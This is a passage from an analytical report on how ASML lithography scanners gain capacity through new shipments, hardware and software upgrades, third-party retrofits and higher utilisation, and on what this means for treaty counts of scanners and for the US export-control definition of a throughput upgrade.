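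Additions are probably much more common now. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML expects demand for its scanners to exceed its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. A chipmaker that can't get enough new scanners has little reason to remove a working one. When a fab gives up an old machine, someone else may buy it. ASML sold 17 used lithography systems of all types in the first half of 2026. If an old scanner is sold abroad, the selling country's count can stay the same while the buying country's rises, and both countries may gain capacity.

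If a treaty capped the number of scanners, a chipmaker at its limit could no longer add machines, so the obvious way to expand would be to replace a slow scanner with a faster one. The cap could therefore encourage growth in capacity that a count of scanners would not show.

Even a state that only wanted to replace worn-out scanners would gain capacity. ASML told investors in July that it expected to run out of 3600Ds in 2026, with perhaps one or two left for 2027. After that, the owner of a broken 3600D will have to buy a used one or a newer model. A new 3800E, at 230 wafers per hour, would provide 44 percent more capacity than the 3600D it replaced. A rule that allowed one new scanner for each scrapped one would therefore hold the count steady but let capacity grow.

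### What ASML's shipment plans add

ASML distinguishes between the number of machines and their capacity when it talks to investors. It shipped 44 low-NA scanners in 2025 and said in April 2026 that it could ship at least 80 in 2027. According to Dolphin Research, ASML also said that those 80 would provide roughly double the wafers-per-hour capacity of the 44. This comparison covers only the machines shipped in each year, not those already in fabs.

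The increase has two parts:

**80 ÷ 44 = 1.82 times as many machines**

**2 ÷ 1.82 = 1.10 times the average speed**

Most of the increase in capacity comes from the larger number of machines, and the rest comes from a 10 percent rise in their average speed. At 2025's average speed, ASML would have to ship 88 machines to provide the same capacity as these 80, so a count of machines alone would miss the equivalent of eight scanners.

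The 10 percent increase in average throughput is plausible. ASML expected most of its 2027 shipments to be 3800Es at 230 wafers per hour, with a small minority of 3800Fs. If ten of the 80 machines were 3800Fs, the average would be 234 wafers per hour, and a 10 percent increase would require a 2025 average of about 213. That would be the average if one machine in eight was a 3600D and the rest were 3800Es at 220. The growth in capacity doesn't depend much on the share of 3600Ds assumed for 2025. Capacity would grow by a factor of 1.93 if ASML had shipped no 3600Ds that year, and by 2.13 if a third of the machines had been 3600Ds.

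In July, ASML (2026) raised its plans to around 65 low-NA machines in 2026 and 30 percent more, or about 85, in 2027. It was also studying a further 30 percent increase for 2028. On a call that month, its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned investors against looking only at the number of "boxes". He said that 30 percent more machines in 2027 would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments, because of the change in models. The average machine would therefore be about 12 percent faster than in 2026, when roughly a fifth of shipments were to be 3600Ds, and speed would account for a third of the growth in shipped capacity between the two years.

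If ASML meets these plans, it will ship about 194 low-NA scanners from 2025 to 2027, 1.3 times the roughly 150 EUV machines that existed worldwide in 2022. The new scanners would have about 1.8 times the rated capacity of the 2022 machines, even if all of those had been 3600Ds. This assumes that the new scanners average 220 wafers per hour, a rough estimate from the model mix. It leaves out the capacity that ASML adds by upgrading scanners already in fabs.

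## How installed machines are made faster

ASML also adds capacity by speeding up scanners already in fabs, which leaves the number of machines unchanged. Its engineers can fit new parts, usually with new software. They can also change the software alone or enable a faster mode under a new licence. Owners can also fit parts without ASML's help.

| Route | What changes | Time out of production | What can rise | What an observer would see |
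|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware package from ASML | Parts, plus the software to use them | Longest, because engineers must open the machine, exchange parts and realign it | Wafers per hour, sometimes accuracy too | Crates, a team of engineers and an idle machine |
| Software or licence change | Control software or enabled options | Short, mostly for test wafers | Wafers per hour | Very little |
| Retrofit without ASML | Stages, lenses or sensors from other suppliers | No public figure | Accuracy, and possibly wafers per hour | Work that looks like a repair |

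### A package of parts and software

The NXT:1950i immersion scanner is a well-documented early case. ASML shipped the first one in 2009, and by July 2011 chipmakers were using more than 80. That month ASML announced a Performance Enhancement Package (PEP), a hardware and software upgrade that raised the scanner's throughput from 175 to 200 wafers per hour at 125 shots per wafer. Owners could have it fitted to existing scanners from the third quarter of 2011. Upgrading 80 machines would have added 2,000 wafers per hour, about the output of eleven more scanners at the old speed.

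The announcement also gives 230 wafers per hour at 96 shots, a figure that can't be compared directly with the original 175.

ASML did not list the new parts, but its figures suggest that they cut overhead rather than the time per shot, although the published rates are too round to settle it. The package cut the time for a 125-shot wafer from 20.6 seconds to 18.0, which raises throughput by 14 percent. ASML advertised a gain of 15 to 20 percent. If the whole saving came from overhead, a 96-shot wafer would have saved the same 2.6 seconds, and its rate would have risen by about 16 percent, which is within the advertised range. If every shot had become slightly faster instead, the 96-shot rate would have risen by only about 13 percent.

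On the same day, ASML announced two other field upgrades for the same scanner. FlexWave corrects small errors in the lens, and Reticle Control compensates for the mask's expansion as it heats up. ASML presented both as improvements to imaging and alignment and claimed no extra wafers per hour for either. An inspector who saw only the word "upgraded" in a service record therefore could not tell whether the machine had become faster.

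### One model name, three speeds

The NXE:3800E went through two upgrades in about a year. Early reports put its throughput at 195 wafers per hour on delivery, rising to 220 later. In July 2025, ASML told investors that it had completed most of the productivity upgrades needed to bring installed 3800Es to full specification, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

By January 2026, ASML had run its 3800E scanner at up to 230 wafers per hour at some customers' fabs, and in April it released that speed as an upgrade. ASML's *Presentation Investor Relations Q1 2026* (2026) lists the upgrade, PEP-E, as an increase from 220 to 230 wafers per hour "at similar overlay performance", which means that the chip's layers line up about as well as before. ASML said that every 3800E could benefit and that the upgrade was available to all customers immediately.

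This second step saves only 0.7 seconds per wafer, which raises throughput by 4.5 percent. A chipmaker would have to upgrade 22 machines to gain the equivalent of one more scanner at the old speed. Even if all 44 low-NA scanners that ASML shipped in 2025 had been 3800Es, upgrading every one would have added the equivalent of only two more scanners.

A fab that received ten 3800Es at 195 wafers per hour and later bought both upgrades would still have gained the equivalent of nearly two extra machines, but a register of model names would not show the increase.

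Delivery dates would not help much either. On the July 2026 call, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that 3800Es shipping in the second half of the year would have the 230 configuration, according to *Q1 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), a page that also includes the July call. An older 3800E might be as fast as these or 15 percent slower, depending on which upgrades its owner had bought.

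The distinction between an upgrade and a new model may also become less clear. An analyst on the July call said that the 3800E and the coming 3800F had very similar base systems, and asked how customers would choose between upgrading an E and buying an F. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, replied that customers wanted both, and that a fab using the two models side by side would see a difference only in speed, not in imaging or alignment. He did not say that ASML would sell a package to turn an E into an F. If it did, the owner would gain another 13 percent in speed, and the nameplate might or might not change.

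### When the upgrade is only software

Fouquet said on the April call that customers like upgrades so much because ASML can provide them immediately, whereas chipmakers have to wait for a new scanner. ASML does this "most of the time" with "a software switch and some qualifications". The transcript that ASML published stops before the analysts' questions, so these quotations come from Futu's *阿斯麥2026Q1業績直播* (2026), a machine-made transcript that misspells his name. AlphaSense's summary of the call includes the same point.

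ASML's transcript of its July interview with Dassen supports the substance of the remark, though not the exact words. Dassen said that much of the upgrade business is "software led" and therefore doesn't take much machine time. Neither man was describing a particular package, so the step from 220 to 230 might still require new parts on some machines. But ASML could hardly have offered it to every customer at once if it had needed a large stock of parts, so most of the increase probably comes from software.

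"Qualification" here means checking that the machine still prints correctly. Engineers expose test wafers at the new speed, measure the width and position of the lines, and release the scanner for production if the results are within limits. ASML has not said how many hours this takes for PEP-E. The cost of the stoppage is easy to work out for any assumed length, however:

**running hours needed to recover lost output = hours stopped × old speed ÷ gain in speed**

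After the upgrade from 220 to 230 wafers per hour, a machine has to run for 22 hours to make up for each hour it stood still. It makes up for an eight-hour stop in about a week and a week-long stop in 22 weeks. After the 2011 package, which raised throughput from 175 to 200, it needs only 7 hours for each hour lost. A fab short of capacity would therefore accept a long stoppage for a large gain but would want a small gain to come through software.

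If software alone makes a scanner faster, its stages, light source and wafer handler must already have been able to work at the higher speed. So when the owner declared the scanner, it already had some of the extra capacity, which ASML had not yet unlocked. A setting that an engineer can switch on can presumably also be switched off, whereas removing a new stage is another major job.

An observer on the fab floor would see little evidence of an upgrade. The scanner looks the same afterwards, and fabs regularly run test wafers for other reasons. An observer who timed the wafers might notice one coming out every 15.7 seconds instead of every 16.4, but a slightly lower dose could have a similar effect. The older NXE:3600D's two ratings imply that each mJ/cm² of dose takes about a quarter of a second, so on that machine a reduction of 3 mJ/cm² would save as much time as PEP-E does. The observer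 would need to know what the machine was printing, or have access to its software records, to tell an upgrade from a lower dose.

### Upgrades in fabs with no room for more machines

Chipmakers' recent behaviour gives some idea of how they would respond to a cap on scanners. Scanners need clean rooms, which take years to build, and Fouquet said in April that a shortage of clean-room space had been one of the main limits on how many machines ASML could ship in 2026. For a chipmaker with a full clean room, that shortage works much like a cap. Demand for upgrades rose sharply because, as Dassen explained in October, an upgrade adds capacity quickly "within your existing footprint" (*Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

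The comparison is imperfect because new scanners were also scarce. By October, ASML was discussing 2028 orders with customers, some of whom wanted to reserve machines for 2029 or 2030. Even with plenty of floor space, chipmakers would have wanted faster tools while they waited. A treaty cap would still create the same incentive, which would remain after new clean rooms opened.

Fouquet said in July that ASML offered upgrades for every version of its low-NA EUV and immersion scanners, and that it planned to create more in 2027 and 2028. Upgrades could therefore make counts out of date for any of these scanners, including models that ASML no longer builds.

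He also said that new scanners mostly go to the newest processes, at 2 nanometres and later 1.4, while many of the upgrades serve the generations before those. Among these older processes, according to ASML, chipmakers are expanding 3-nanometre capacity to make the latest AI accelerators and investing in 5- and 4-nanometre production for other chips that AI needs. An old declaration may therefore go out of date fastest at plants that already make AI chips, even if they receive few new machines.

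### What ASML's sales figures show

ASML includes its upgrade business in one published figure, Installed Base Management sales, which it defines as "net service and field option sales". A field option is an extra for a machine already at a customer's site. These sales were about €2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2025 (ASML, 2025), about €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (ASML, 2026) and €2.8 billion in the second, according to ASML's July release. ASML gave the third-quarter figure and a fourth-quarter forecast on its October call.

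| Quarter | Installed Base Management sales (€ million) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 2,096 | |
| Q3 2025 | 1,962 | |
| Q4 2025 | 2,134 | |
| Q1 2026 | 2,488 | |
| Q2 2026 | 2,762 | +32% |
| Q3 2026 | about 3,300 | +68% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | about 3,700 | +73% |

Upgrades account for a good part of this growth. Sales were about 10 percent above ASML's forecast in the second quarter of 2026 and about 14 percent above it in the third. Both times the company gave upgrades as the main reason. In April, Dassen had told analysts he was not counting on upgrades being as strong again as they were in the first quarter. ASML expected these sales to grow by more than 30 percent in 2026 when it gave its forecast in July, and by about 50 percent by October.

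The company that makes the upgrades underestimated demand for them two quarters in a row, even though it talks to all the buyers. A treaty body that tried to correct an old count by assuming a fixed yearly rate of upgrading would probably be less accurate.

The sales figure does not measure added capacity either, because it includes service. Dassen said that service sales grow with the number of installed machines "almost by definition", but he was less sure how strong the upgrade business would be in 2027. The total can also hide a change in the mix of service and upgrades. In July 2025, ASML said that upgrades had been strong in the first half of the year and that it expected service to drive sales in the second half. If that forecast was right, the fourth quarter added less capacity than the second quarter, even though its sales were almost 2 percent higher.

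Upgrade revenue includes more than speed improvements, since FlexWave and Reticle Control would count as field options just as a productivity package would. A euro of upgrade revenue also does not correspond to a fixed gain in speed, because ASML prices its products by their value to the customer and charges for software that costs little to copy as well as for parts that are expensive to make.

That difference in cost affects ASML's profits. Dassen said in April that software-based upgrades have very high gross margins, meaning that most of the price is left after the direct cost of supplying them, and that other upgrades have lower margins. He attributed the company's high first-quarter margin partly to such products. An unusually profitable quarter might therefore mean that many owners bought software upgrades, but it can also have other causes. For example, ASML's EUV service business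 lost money four or five years ago and now earns close to the company average. Worldwide sales and profit totals also don't show which country's machines became faster.

### The 1,000-watt source

The largest throughput increase in ASML's published plans depends on a stronger EUV light source. ASML's *Our business strategy* dates the first demonstration of a 1,000-watt source to April 2025. A year later, ASML told investors that low-NA scanners would reach at least 330 wafers per hour at the start of the next decade, and Fouquet gave the year as 2031 in ASML's video interview.

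Drift depends heavily on whether machines already in fabs will be able to use the new source. Neither April statement contains such a promise, and both refer to low-NA EUV in general, which could mean future models, older ones with a retrofit, or both. ASML would have a commercial reason to offer a retrofit, since it sells upgrades for every version of these scanners and many customers are asking for more.

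A new source alone would not bring an old scanner to 330 wafers per hour. The NXE:3600D takes 22.5 seconds per wafer at a dose of 30 mJ/cm² and 20 seconds at 20 mJ/cm². A straight line through those two points gives about 15 seconds per wafer, or 240 wafers per hour, at a dose of zero, which is equivalent to unlimited light. The maximum could be lower if the stages already limit the speed at 20 mJ/cm². Reaching 330 wafers per hour means finishing one every 10.9 seconds, so the 3600D would need faster stages and probably a faster wafer handler too. The 3800E has both, but its time per wafer would still have to fall by almost 5 seconds from 15.7. ASML credits the planned 330 "in large part" to source power, which suggests that other parts will change as well.

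A retrofit could nevertheless speed up a scanner by more than the change in its rated throughput suggests. If a new source gave a 3600D twice as much light, its rate at 30 mJ/cm² would rise from 160 to between 180 and 192 wafers per hour, a gain of 13 to 20 percent. On a layer that needs 60 mJ/cm², its rate would rise from an estimated 80 to 120 wafers per hour to 160, a gain of 33 to 100 percent. A treaty that recorded only the rated throughput at 30 mJ/cm² would understate the gain for a fab with many high-dose layers.

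Unlike PEP-E, this upgrade would be fairly easy to notice. Engineers would have to bring in new hardware and stop the scanner to install it, and ASML would know which machines had received it.

### Retrofits without ASML

In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs had improved older immersion scanners with stages, lenses and sensors from secondary markets for used machines and parts. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and gave no figure for any increase in wafers per hour. Its report is good reason to think that such work happens, but does not show how much capacity the work adds.

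The parts suggest that speed may not have been the main aim. A better stage can move faster, but it can also position the wafer more accurately. A better lens prints a cleaner image but does little for speed. Better sensors improve alignment, but save time only if measuring a wafer takes longer than exposing the previous one. Accuracy is especially valuable to a fab without EUV machines, which has to print its finest layers in several immersion passes that must line up closely. With better accuracy, such a fab could make more working chips, or more advanced ones, at the same number of wafers per hour.

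Fitting a faster stage does not guarantee a faster scanner. ASML's 2011 package included software as well as hardware, and a Chinese fab working without ASML might not have software that could drive the new stage at full speed. The fab could write its own software or accept only the gain in accuracy.

No one has published a figure for the gain in speed, so an analyst can only set rough limits. The gain could be zero. It is unlikely to exceed about 28 percent, which is how much faster the NXT:2050i is than an NXT:1950i with its package, assuming comparable conditions. To get all of that by putting the newer model's parts into the older one, an owner would have to replace most of what makes the two models different, which is close to building another scanner. The usual gain is probably much nearer zero.

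This work would also not appear in Installed Base Management sales, because the money goes to someone other than ASML. The omission is most likely to matter where export controls restrict what ASML may sell or service, since owners there have the strongest reason to use other suppliers.

Even an inspector who watched the work might not be able to tell whether it was a repair or an upgrade. Stages and sensors wear out or fail, and engineers replace them in the same way whether they want to restore the machine or improve it. Sometimes they may have to install a later version of a part because the original is no longer available. ASML expected to stop building 3600Ds once it had used up the optics that Zeiss, its lens and mirror supplier, makes for that model. An owner who replaces a broken part with a later version has repaired the scanner and may also have upgraded it.

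The machine's speeds before and after the work would help an inspector tell repair from upgrade, but only if the inspector also knew its speed when new. Suppose a scanner that once ran at 175 wafers per hour has slowed to 160, and a replacement stage brings it to 190. The first 15 wafers per hour of that gain are repair and the other 15 are upgrade. An inspector who knew only the speeds before and after might count all 30 as new capacity, and the owner could truthfully reply that the old stage had been failing.

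## From rated speed to wafers actually exposed

An NXE:3600D running nonstop for a year at its rated 160 wafers per hour would complete 1.4 million wafer passes. In 2022 the average EUV scanner completed about 340,000. Fabs therefore have a lot of room to raise output without buying new machines or upgrades, and between 2019 and 2022 they used some of it.

The 2022 average comes from slides by Maas and colleagues, which give running totals of the wafers exposed on ASML's EUV machines and of the machines shipped. The table divides the wafers exposed in each period by the average of the machine counts at the start and end of that period.

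| Period | Wafers exposed | Average number of machines | Wafers per machine per day | Wafers per machine per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 million | 40 | 410 | 17 |
| 2020 | 16 million | 69 | 630 | 26 |
| 2021 | 33 million | 106 | 850 | 36 |
| 2022 | 52 million | 154 | 930 | 39 |
| First quarter of 2023 | 13 million | 186 | 780 | 32 |

The totals are in whole millions, so the daily figure for 2019 could be from 340 to 480. Even so, output per machine roughly doubled in three years, and faster models explain only part of that. Most machines in 2019 were NXE:3400Bs, which process about 112 wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm². Even if every machine had been a 3600D by 2022, which was far from the case, average speed would have risen by only 43 percent.

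Output per machine then fell in early 2023, although the fleet was still growing. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, mentions a severe downturn in the memory-chip market in 2023. Memory makers also use EUV scanners, some of which probably had less work.

### Time lost to repairs, maintenance and upgrades

Cutress (2019), in *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, reported that early EUV scanners were available about 75 percent of the time on average over 13 weeks. Customers who took fewer updates averaged around 85 percent, so updates caused a good part of the downtime. A fab that stopped updating its scanners could therefore gain 13 percent more running hours, though it would miss any improvements the updates offered. A register of upgrades would show no change at that fab while its output rose.

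Many of the other stoppages came from the light source, where a laser hits droplets of tin to make EUV light. The droplet generator and the collector mirror caused the most lost availability on the 3400B, according to Jones (2020), in *SPIE 2020*. ASML gave the next model, the 3400C, automatic tin refills, a nozzle that engineers can change quickly and a door to reach the mirror. Cutress put the time to replace a defective mirror at 8 to 10 hours, down from 48.

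Availability then improved. In early 2021, SemiWiki gave figures of about 85 percent for the 3400B and 90 percent for the 3400C. A year later, after talking to ASML, it reported a little under 90 percent for the whole EUV fleet and about 93 percent for the 3600D, close to the 95 percent typical of DUV scanners. Individual machines varied much more, from 75 to 95 percent in mid-2021.

Some of this improvement may be a change of definition, with the later figures leaving out time spent on upgrades. Jones gave an average of 85 percent for the 3400B a few months after Cutress reported 75 percent, and Cutress also gave 85 percent for customers who took fewer updates. If the figures are comparable, the rise from 75 to 90 percent gave the fleet 20 percent more running hours. Further gains would be small, since going from 90 to 95 percent would add less than 6 percent.

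### Running below the rated speed

A scanner that is fit to run may still be slower than its rating. ASML's target of 220 wafers per hour for the NXE:3800E assumes a clean collector, and collectors get dirty in use. In 2021 they took about 46 days to lose 10 percent of the light, according to *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, Chen's summary of an ASML talk. On a 3600D, that loss would reduce 160 wafers per hour to between 144 and 154.

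Scanners expose fewer wafers per hour at higher doses. Jones believed in 2020 that fabs were already using more than 30 mJ/cm² for 7-nanometre logic chips. *Explaining ppm-level Stochastic Defectivity in a 3nm Via EUV Lithography Process* (Chen, 2026) models a layer of connecting holes at 89 mJ/cm², almost three times the rated dose. This is a simulation, so it doesn't establish what any fab uses. However, the resists in van Schoot's slides also needed more than 30 mJ/cm² for dense patterns.

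### Waiting, testing and research

A working scanner can have no wafers to expose because orders are low or another machine in the fab is holding up the line. At other times it exposes wafers that will never become products, such as the test wafers engineers run after a repair or upgrade.

Totals of "wafers exposed" usually include non-production wafers. Intel has processed more than a million wafers on its high-NA scanners, for example, but ASML explains that the number covers early tool certification, testing and research as well as volume production. An analyst who counted them all as production would overstate how many chips the machines had made.

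Chipmakers don't normally publish how long their scanners wait, but an analyst can roughly estimate it by first accounting for the other losses. The table shows this calculation for an NXE:3400C, the second-fastest of the three main models in use in 2022.

| Condition | Passes per year |
|---|---|
| 135 wafers per hour, every hour of the year | 1,180,000 |
| The same, but fit to run 90% of the time | 1,060,000 |
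| The same, with every layer at 60 mJ/cm² | 540,000–650,000 |
| Average EUV scanner in 2022 | 340,000 |

At the reference dose of 30 mJ/cm², the average machine would have needed 32 percent of its available hours to expose the wafers it did. Even at twice that dose on every layer, it would have needed only 52 to 63 percent. The true average dose is unknown, so it is also unknown how much of the gap between rated and actual output came from machines running slowly and how much from machines waiting. But repairs and high doses together probably don't account for the whole gap.

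### Fred Chen's estimate

*Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Fred Chen, 2023) estimates quarterly output from ASML's wafer totals. Chen had totals for only five dates, so he fitted a quartic polynomial to them to estimate the missing quarters. He then divided each quarter's increase in the total by the average number of machines and by 90 days. For the last quarter of 2022, this gave 904 wafers per machine per day, or fewer than 40 an hour, compared with reported speeds of 120 to 180 an hour.

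Chen's quartic has five coefficients, so it passes exactly through any five points, and he had no sixth point to test it against. His figures rise above 1,000 wafers a day in a couple of quarters before falling to 904, and that movement may come from the curve rather than the fabs. The low level is better supported, because the simple average for 2022, which needs no curve, is about 930.

Both calculations also divide by the number of machines shipped, which includes scanners still being installed and tested. If every machine took six months to start work, those in use at the end of 2022 would have averaged about 1,090 wafers a day, or 45 an hour. This delay would explain only a small part of the gap between rated speed and actual output.

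Chen offers several explanations. The machines may stand idle most of the time. They may be under maintenance, although he cites reported uptime of more than 90 percent. Fabs may be using doses above 100 mJ/cm², which he finds hard to reconcile with all the work that went into reaching the published speeds. Or ASML may count each wafer only once, even if it goes through several EUV passes.

The last explanation can't be right for ordinary production. If each wafer made 15 passes and ASML counted it once, 904 wafers a day would mean 13,560 passes a day per machine, but a 3600D running at its rated speed can make only 3,840.

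Chen tries to defend the idea by supposing that most of the wafers were for research and were exposed only once. In one of his scenarios, the machines spend 5.3 percent of their time on production, 28 percent on research and 67 percent idle, and each production wafer receives 57 exposures. These figures are inconsistent. The scenario has the fleet producing 247,333 wafers a month, which would take 14 million passes at 57 exposures each. At his assumed 120 wafers per hour, all 181 machines would have to run for 90 percent of the month to complete those passes, so they could not be idle for 67 percent of it.

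The scenarios are guesses about how to divide one measured total, and Chen presents them as possibilities. He concludes that either the machines were idle more than 60 percent of the time, or very high doses often slowed them to less than 40 wafers per hour. A mixture of moderately high doses, waiting and newly delivered machines fits the data at least as well, and none of the three has to be extreme.

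Individual machines also differ widely from the average. Maas and colleagues counted 51 machines that exposed more than 500,000 wafers each in 2022, up from 15 in 2021 and one in 2020. Those 51 exposed at least 25.5 million wafers, about half of the world total. If the whole fleet had averaged 500,000 wafers per machine, total output would have been 48 percent higher.

In February 2022 a customer's 3600D exposed more than 3,000 wafers in a day, and in June one averaged more than 2,900 a day for a week. The weekly record works out at 121 wafers per hour, about three quarters of the machine's rating and three times the fleet average. These are records for single machines, possibly on layers with low doses, and no fab could expect all its scanners to match them. They do show that a scanner in a working fab can come fairly close to its rated speed.

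### How TSMC got more from each machine

TSMC, which owned 56 percent of the world's EUV scanners in 2023, has published figures on its progress. Shilov (2024) reports them in *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* as multiples of the 2019 level.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative EUV machines | 1 | 10 |
| EUV wafers | 1 | 30 |
| Wafers per day per machine | 1 | 2 |

Ten times as many machines, each exposing twice as many wafers, should produce twenty times the output, not thirty. Shilov doesn't give TSMC's definitions, and a few things could explain the difference.

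The number of machines increased 10.4 times and wafers per machine increased 2.4 times, for a combined increase of about 25 times. A slide might show that as 30, so rounding could be enough to explain the difference.

The date of the machine count could also matter, because the "cumulative" figure is probably the year-end number, while the wafers come from the machines working during the year. The world's fleet of these scanners nearly doubled in 2019, from 27 to 53, so many of TSMC's machines may have arrived too late to expose many wafers that year. If an average of half the year-end number were working in 2019 and three quarters in 2023, the working fleet grew fifteenfold, and doubling the output per machine gives exactly a thirtyfold increase in wafers.

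Or TSMC may calculate wafers per day only for days when a machine is running. Reduced downtime would then raise total output without raising the daily figure. But to close the gap by itself, it would have to raise output by a further 50 percent, and the industry's improvement in uptime from 75 to 90 percent raises it by only 20 percent.

The mismatch would be worse if TSMC's "EUV wafers" are finished wafers. Its scanners' workload would then have grown more than thirtyfold, because newer processes need more passes. Jones gives 5 to 7 EUV layers for the 7-nanometre generation and 12 to 14 for the next one. The safest conclusion is that output per machine rose two- to threefold.

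TSMC credits changes to the exposure dose and the resist, better pellicles and less downtime. It was also receiving faster scanners, so Shilov's comment that it apparently achieved all this with its own innovations is hard to believe. Replacing every 3400B with a 3600D would have raised speed by 43 percent, and raising availability from 75 to 90 percent would bring the total gain to about 70 percent. Process changes would then have to raise output per machine by at least another 17 percent to double it, or 75 percent to triple it.

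Patel and Koch (2025) point out in *High-NA is Here (for R&amp;D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* that small improvements in a resist's sensitivity can have a big effect on EUV throughput. If a more sensitive resist let a fab reduce the dose on one layer from 60 to 40 mJ/cm², a 3600D would print that layer 20 to 50 percent faster, a gain comparable to the 44 percent from replacing the machine with the newest 3800E. Metal-oxide resists absorb about four times as much EUV light as conventional ones, according to SemiWiki, and might print lines at a spacing of 35 nanometres with only 30 to 40 mJ/cm².

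Pellicles affect both speed and downtime. TSMC claims its own pellicles last four times as long as commercial ones, so the fab stops production less often to replace them. A clearer pellicle also lets the scanner work faster. By 2022 the best pellicles transmitted more than 90 percent of the light on each crossing, which puts at least 18 percent more light on the wafer than one that transmits 83 percent.

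Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* adds predictive maintenance and better job scheduling to the list, but much of the article is openly speculative because TSMC has disclosed few details.

Changes to the dose, resist or pellicle don't appear in a scanner's model name or upgrade record. The dose is a setting in the recipe for a layer, the resist is loaded into the track, and the pellicle is attached to the mask. An inspector could check every part and software version in the scanner without detecting any of these changes.

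Chen (2025) notes in *EUV Resist Degradation with Outgassing at Higher Doses* that fabs can choose higher doses to reduce random defects. A fab that moves to a more demanding process may therefore expose fewer wafers per hour on the same machines while making more advanced chips.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The ASML totals used in these calculations end in early 2023. More recent evidence is patchy, but it suggests that scanners still expose far fewer wafers than their rated speeds would allow.

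The best numbers are for high-NA machines. ASML's annual report says its customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on them by the end of 2025. TrendForce (2026) reported a total of more than 1.35 million by September 2026, with ten machines running at four customers. An increase of about 950,000 in eight months works out at 390 wafers per machine per day, or 16 an hour, compared with the 135 an hour that the newest model reached in acceptance tests. The true average is probably somewhat higher, because some of the ten machines may have started work during the year. That may not hold if the later total also includes wafers that ASML exposed itself.

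High-NA machines each expose 390 wafers a day, roughly what low-NA machines did in 2019, just before their output doubled. Some of the same improvement is already under way. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, reports availability of 84 percent in July and a target of 90 percent for the fourth quarter. Reaching that target would add 7 percent to running hours, and further gains could follow as chipmakers move from research to production.

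In *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, Chen (2026) estimates the throughput of low-NA machines from a purchase. In March 2026 the Korean memory maker SK hynix filed notice of an order that he puts at around 20 EUV machines. He calculates that five machines could print five layers on 100,000 wafers a month if each ran at 174 wafers per hour for 80 percent of the time. Memory chips have about ten layers that need EUV, so ten machines should be enough for that volume. If SK hynix needs 20, each must average about 87 wafers per hour while running.

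Chen again suggests very high doses or low utilisation, perhaps 20 percent or less. But SK hynix may be planning for more than 100,000 wafers a month, or buying ahead for later processes. Either would explain a large order even if the machines aren't slow, so the purchase is weak evidence about their speed.

Fabs also seem to be running their scanners more. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* lists "higher levels of lithography tool use for certain customers" among the reasons for higher service and upgrade sales in 2025. It lists field upgrades separately, so this is extra use of machines that customers already had. Because chipmakers are short of capacity in 2026, the average low-NA scanner is probably busier now than in 2022 and has less room for further growth in use.

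### How much room there is below the ceiling

Each of the invented fab's ten scanners completes 900,000 passes per year, 2.7 times the real average for 2022. That rate is high but possible, since the weekly record of 2,900 wafers a day, if sustained all year, would exceed a million.

Suppose instead that the fab owned ten 3600Ds and used each only as much as the average machine was used in 2022. At 30 mJ/cm², they could make at most 14 million passes a year but would complete 3.4 million. If orders picked up and the fab reduced its doses, it could reach 9 million without a new machine, part or licence, so even a perfect record of models and upgrades would not show the increase.

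The record would still have given a correct upper limit on the fab's output, provided that the rating assumed a low enough dose. A limit based on the 3600D's rating at 30 mJ/cm² would be too low for a fab with very sensitive resists. Monitors who fear a sudden push to make chips need this upper limit more than they need last year's output, because a state in a hurry would try to use every available hour. To learn what a fab is actually making, monitors need a count of the wafers its scanners expose, and a count taken in a slump like that of early 2023 would be a poor guide to the following year.

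## How export controls define a throughput upgrade

If states had to declare scanner upgrades, they would need to agree on what an upgrade is. US law has contained a definition since December 2024, when the government tightened its limits on chipmaking equipment for China. The definition comes from *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive goods. The rule added entry 3B993.f.3 to the bureau's list of those goods.

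### The wording

The entry covers goods "designed or modified to increase the number of wafers processed per hour" of certain scanners by more than 1 percent, "averaged over any time interval".

One percent is a small increase. On a scanner that runs at 220 wafers per hour, it is 2.2 wafers per hour, or 0.16 seconds per wafer. ASML's 2011 package for the NXT:1950i raised throughput by 14 percent, and even the small step from 220 to 230 wafers per hour on the NXE:3800E was 4.5 percent.

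A percentage also goes out of date more slowly than a fixed speed. Another entry on the same list covers certain annealing machines, which heat wafers, if they can process more than 0.005 square metres a minute, or only about four 300-millimetre wafers an hour.

But the entry doesn't give a baseline for the percentage. It could be the manufacturer's rating, the speed at export or the speed just before the work. In the last case, even restoring a worn scanner counts as a gain. The words "designed or modified to increase" suggest that whether a part is controlled depends on its purpose, which would exempt an ordinary replacement but probably not a later version built to run faster.

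Because the entry doesn't give a baseline, it also doesn't specify whether to combine a series of small upgrades. Ten upgrades of 0.9 percent each would raise throughput by 9.4 percent, although none of them crosses the threshold alone.

The definition also does not specify a dose or a number of fields, although both affect how much speed an upgrade adds. A cautious exporter would have to assume that a gain under any normal conditions counts.

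The bureau doesn't explain the averaging clause, but a literal reading makes the entry much broader. A mode that runs 10 percent faster for one hour a day would be covered because it raises the average for that hour by 10 percent, even though it raises the daily average by only 0.4 percent. Over a long interval, the average includes the time when the scanner is stopped. A part designed to raise availability from 90 to 92 percent would therefore be covered, because it would raise the monthly average by 2.2 percent without changing the rated throughput.

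If exporters ignored the purpose of a part, this reading would cover almost every repair, since a broken scanner processes no wafers and fixing it raises its throughput. The line between repair and upgrade therefore depends on the words "designed or modified", and the seller knows best what a part is for.

### Which scanners the entry covers

The entry applies to scanners in two other categories on the list, 3B001.f.1 and 3B993.f.1. The bureau defines them by technical tests:

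| Category | Wavelength | Finest feature | Overlay error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B001.f.1 | Shorter than 193 nm | No test | No test |
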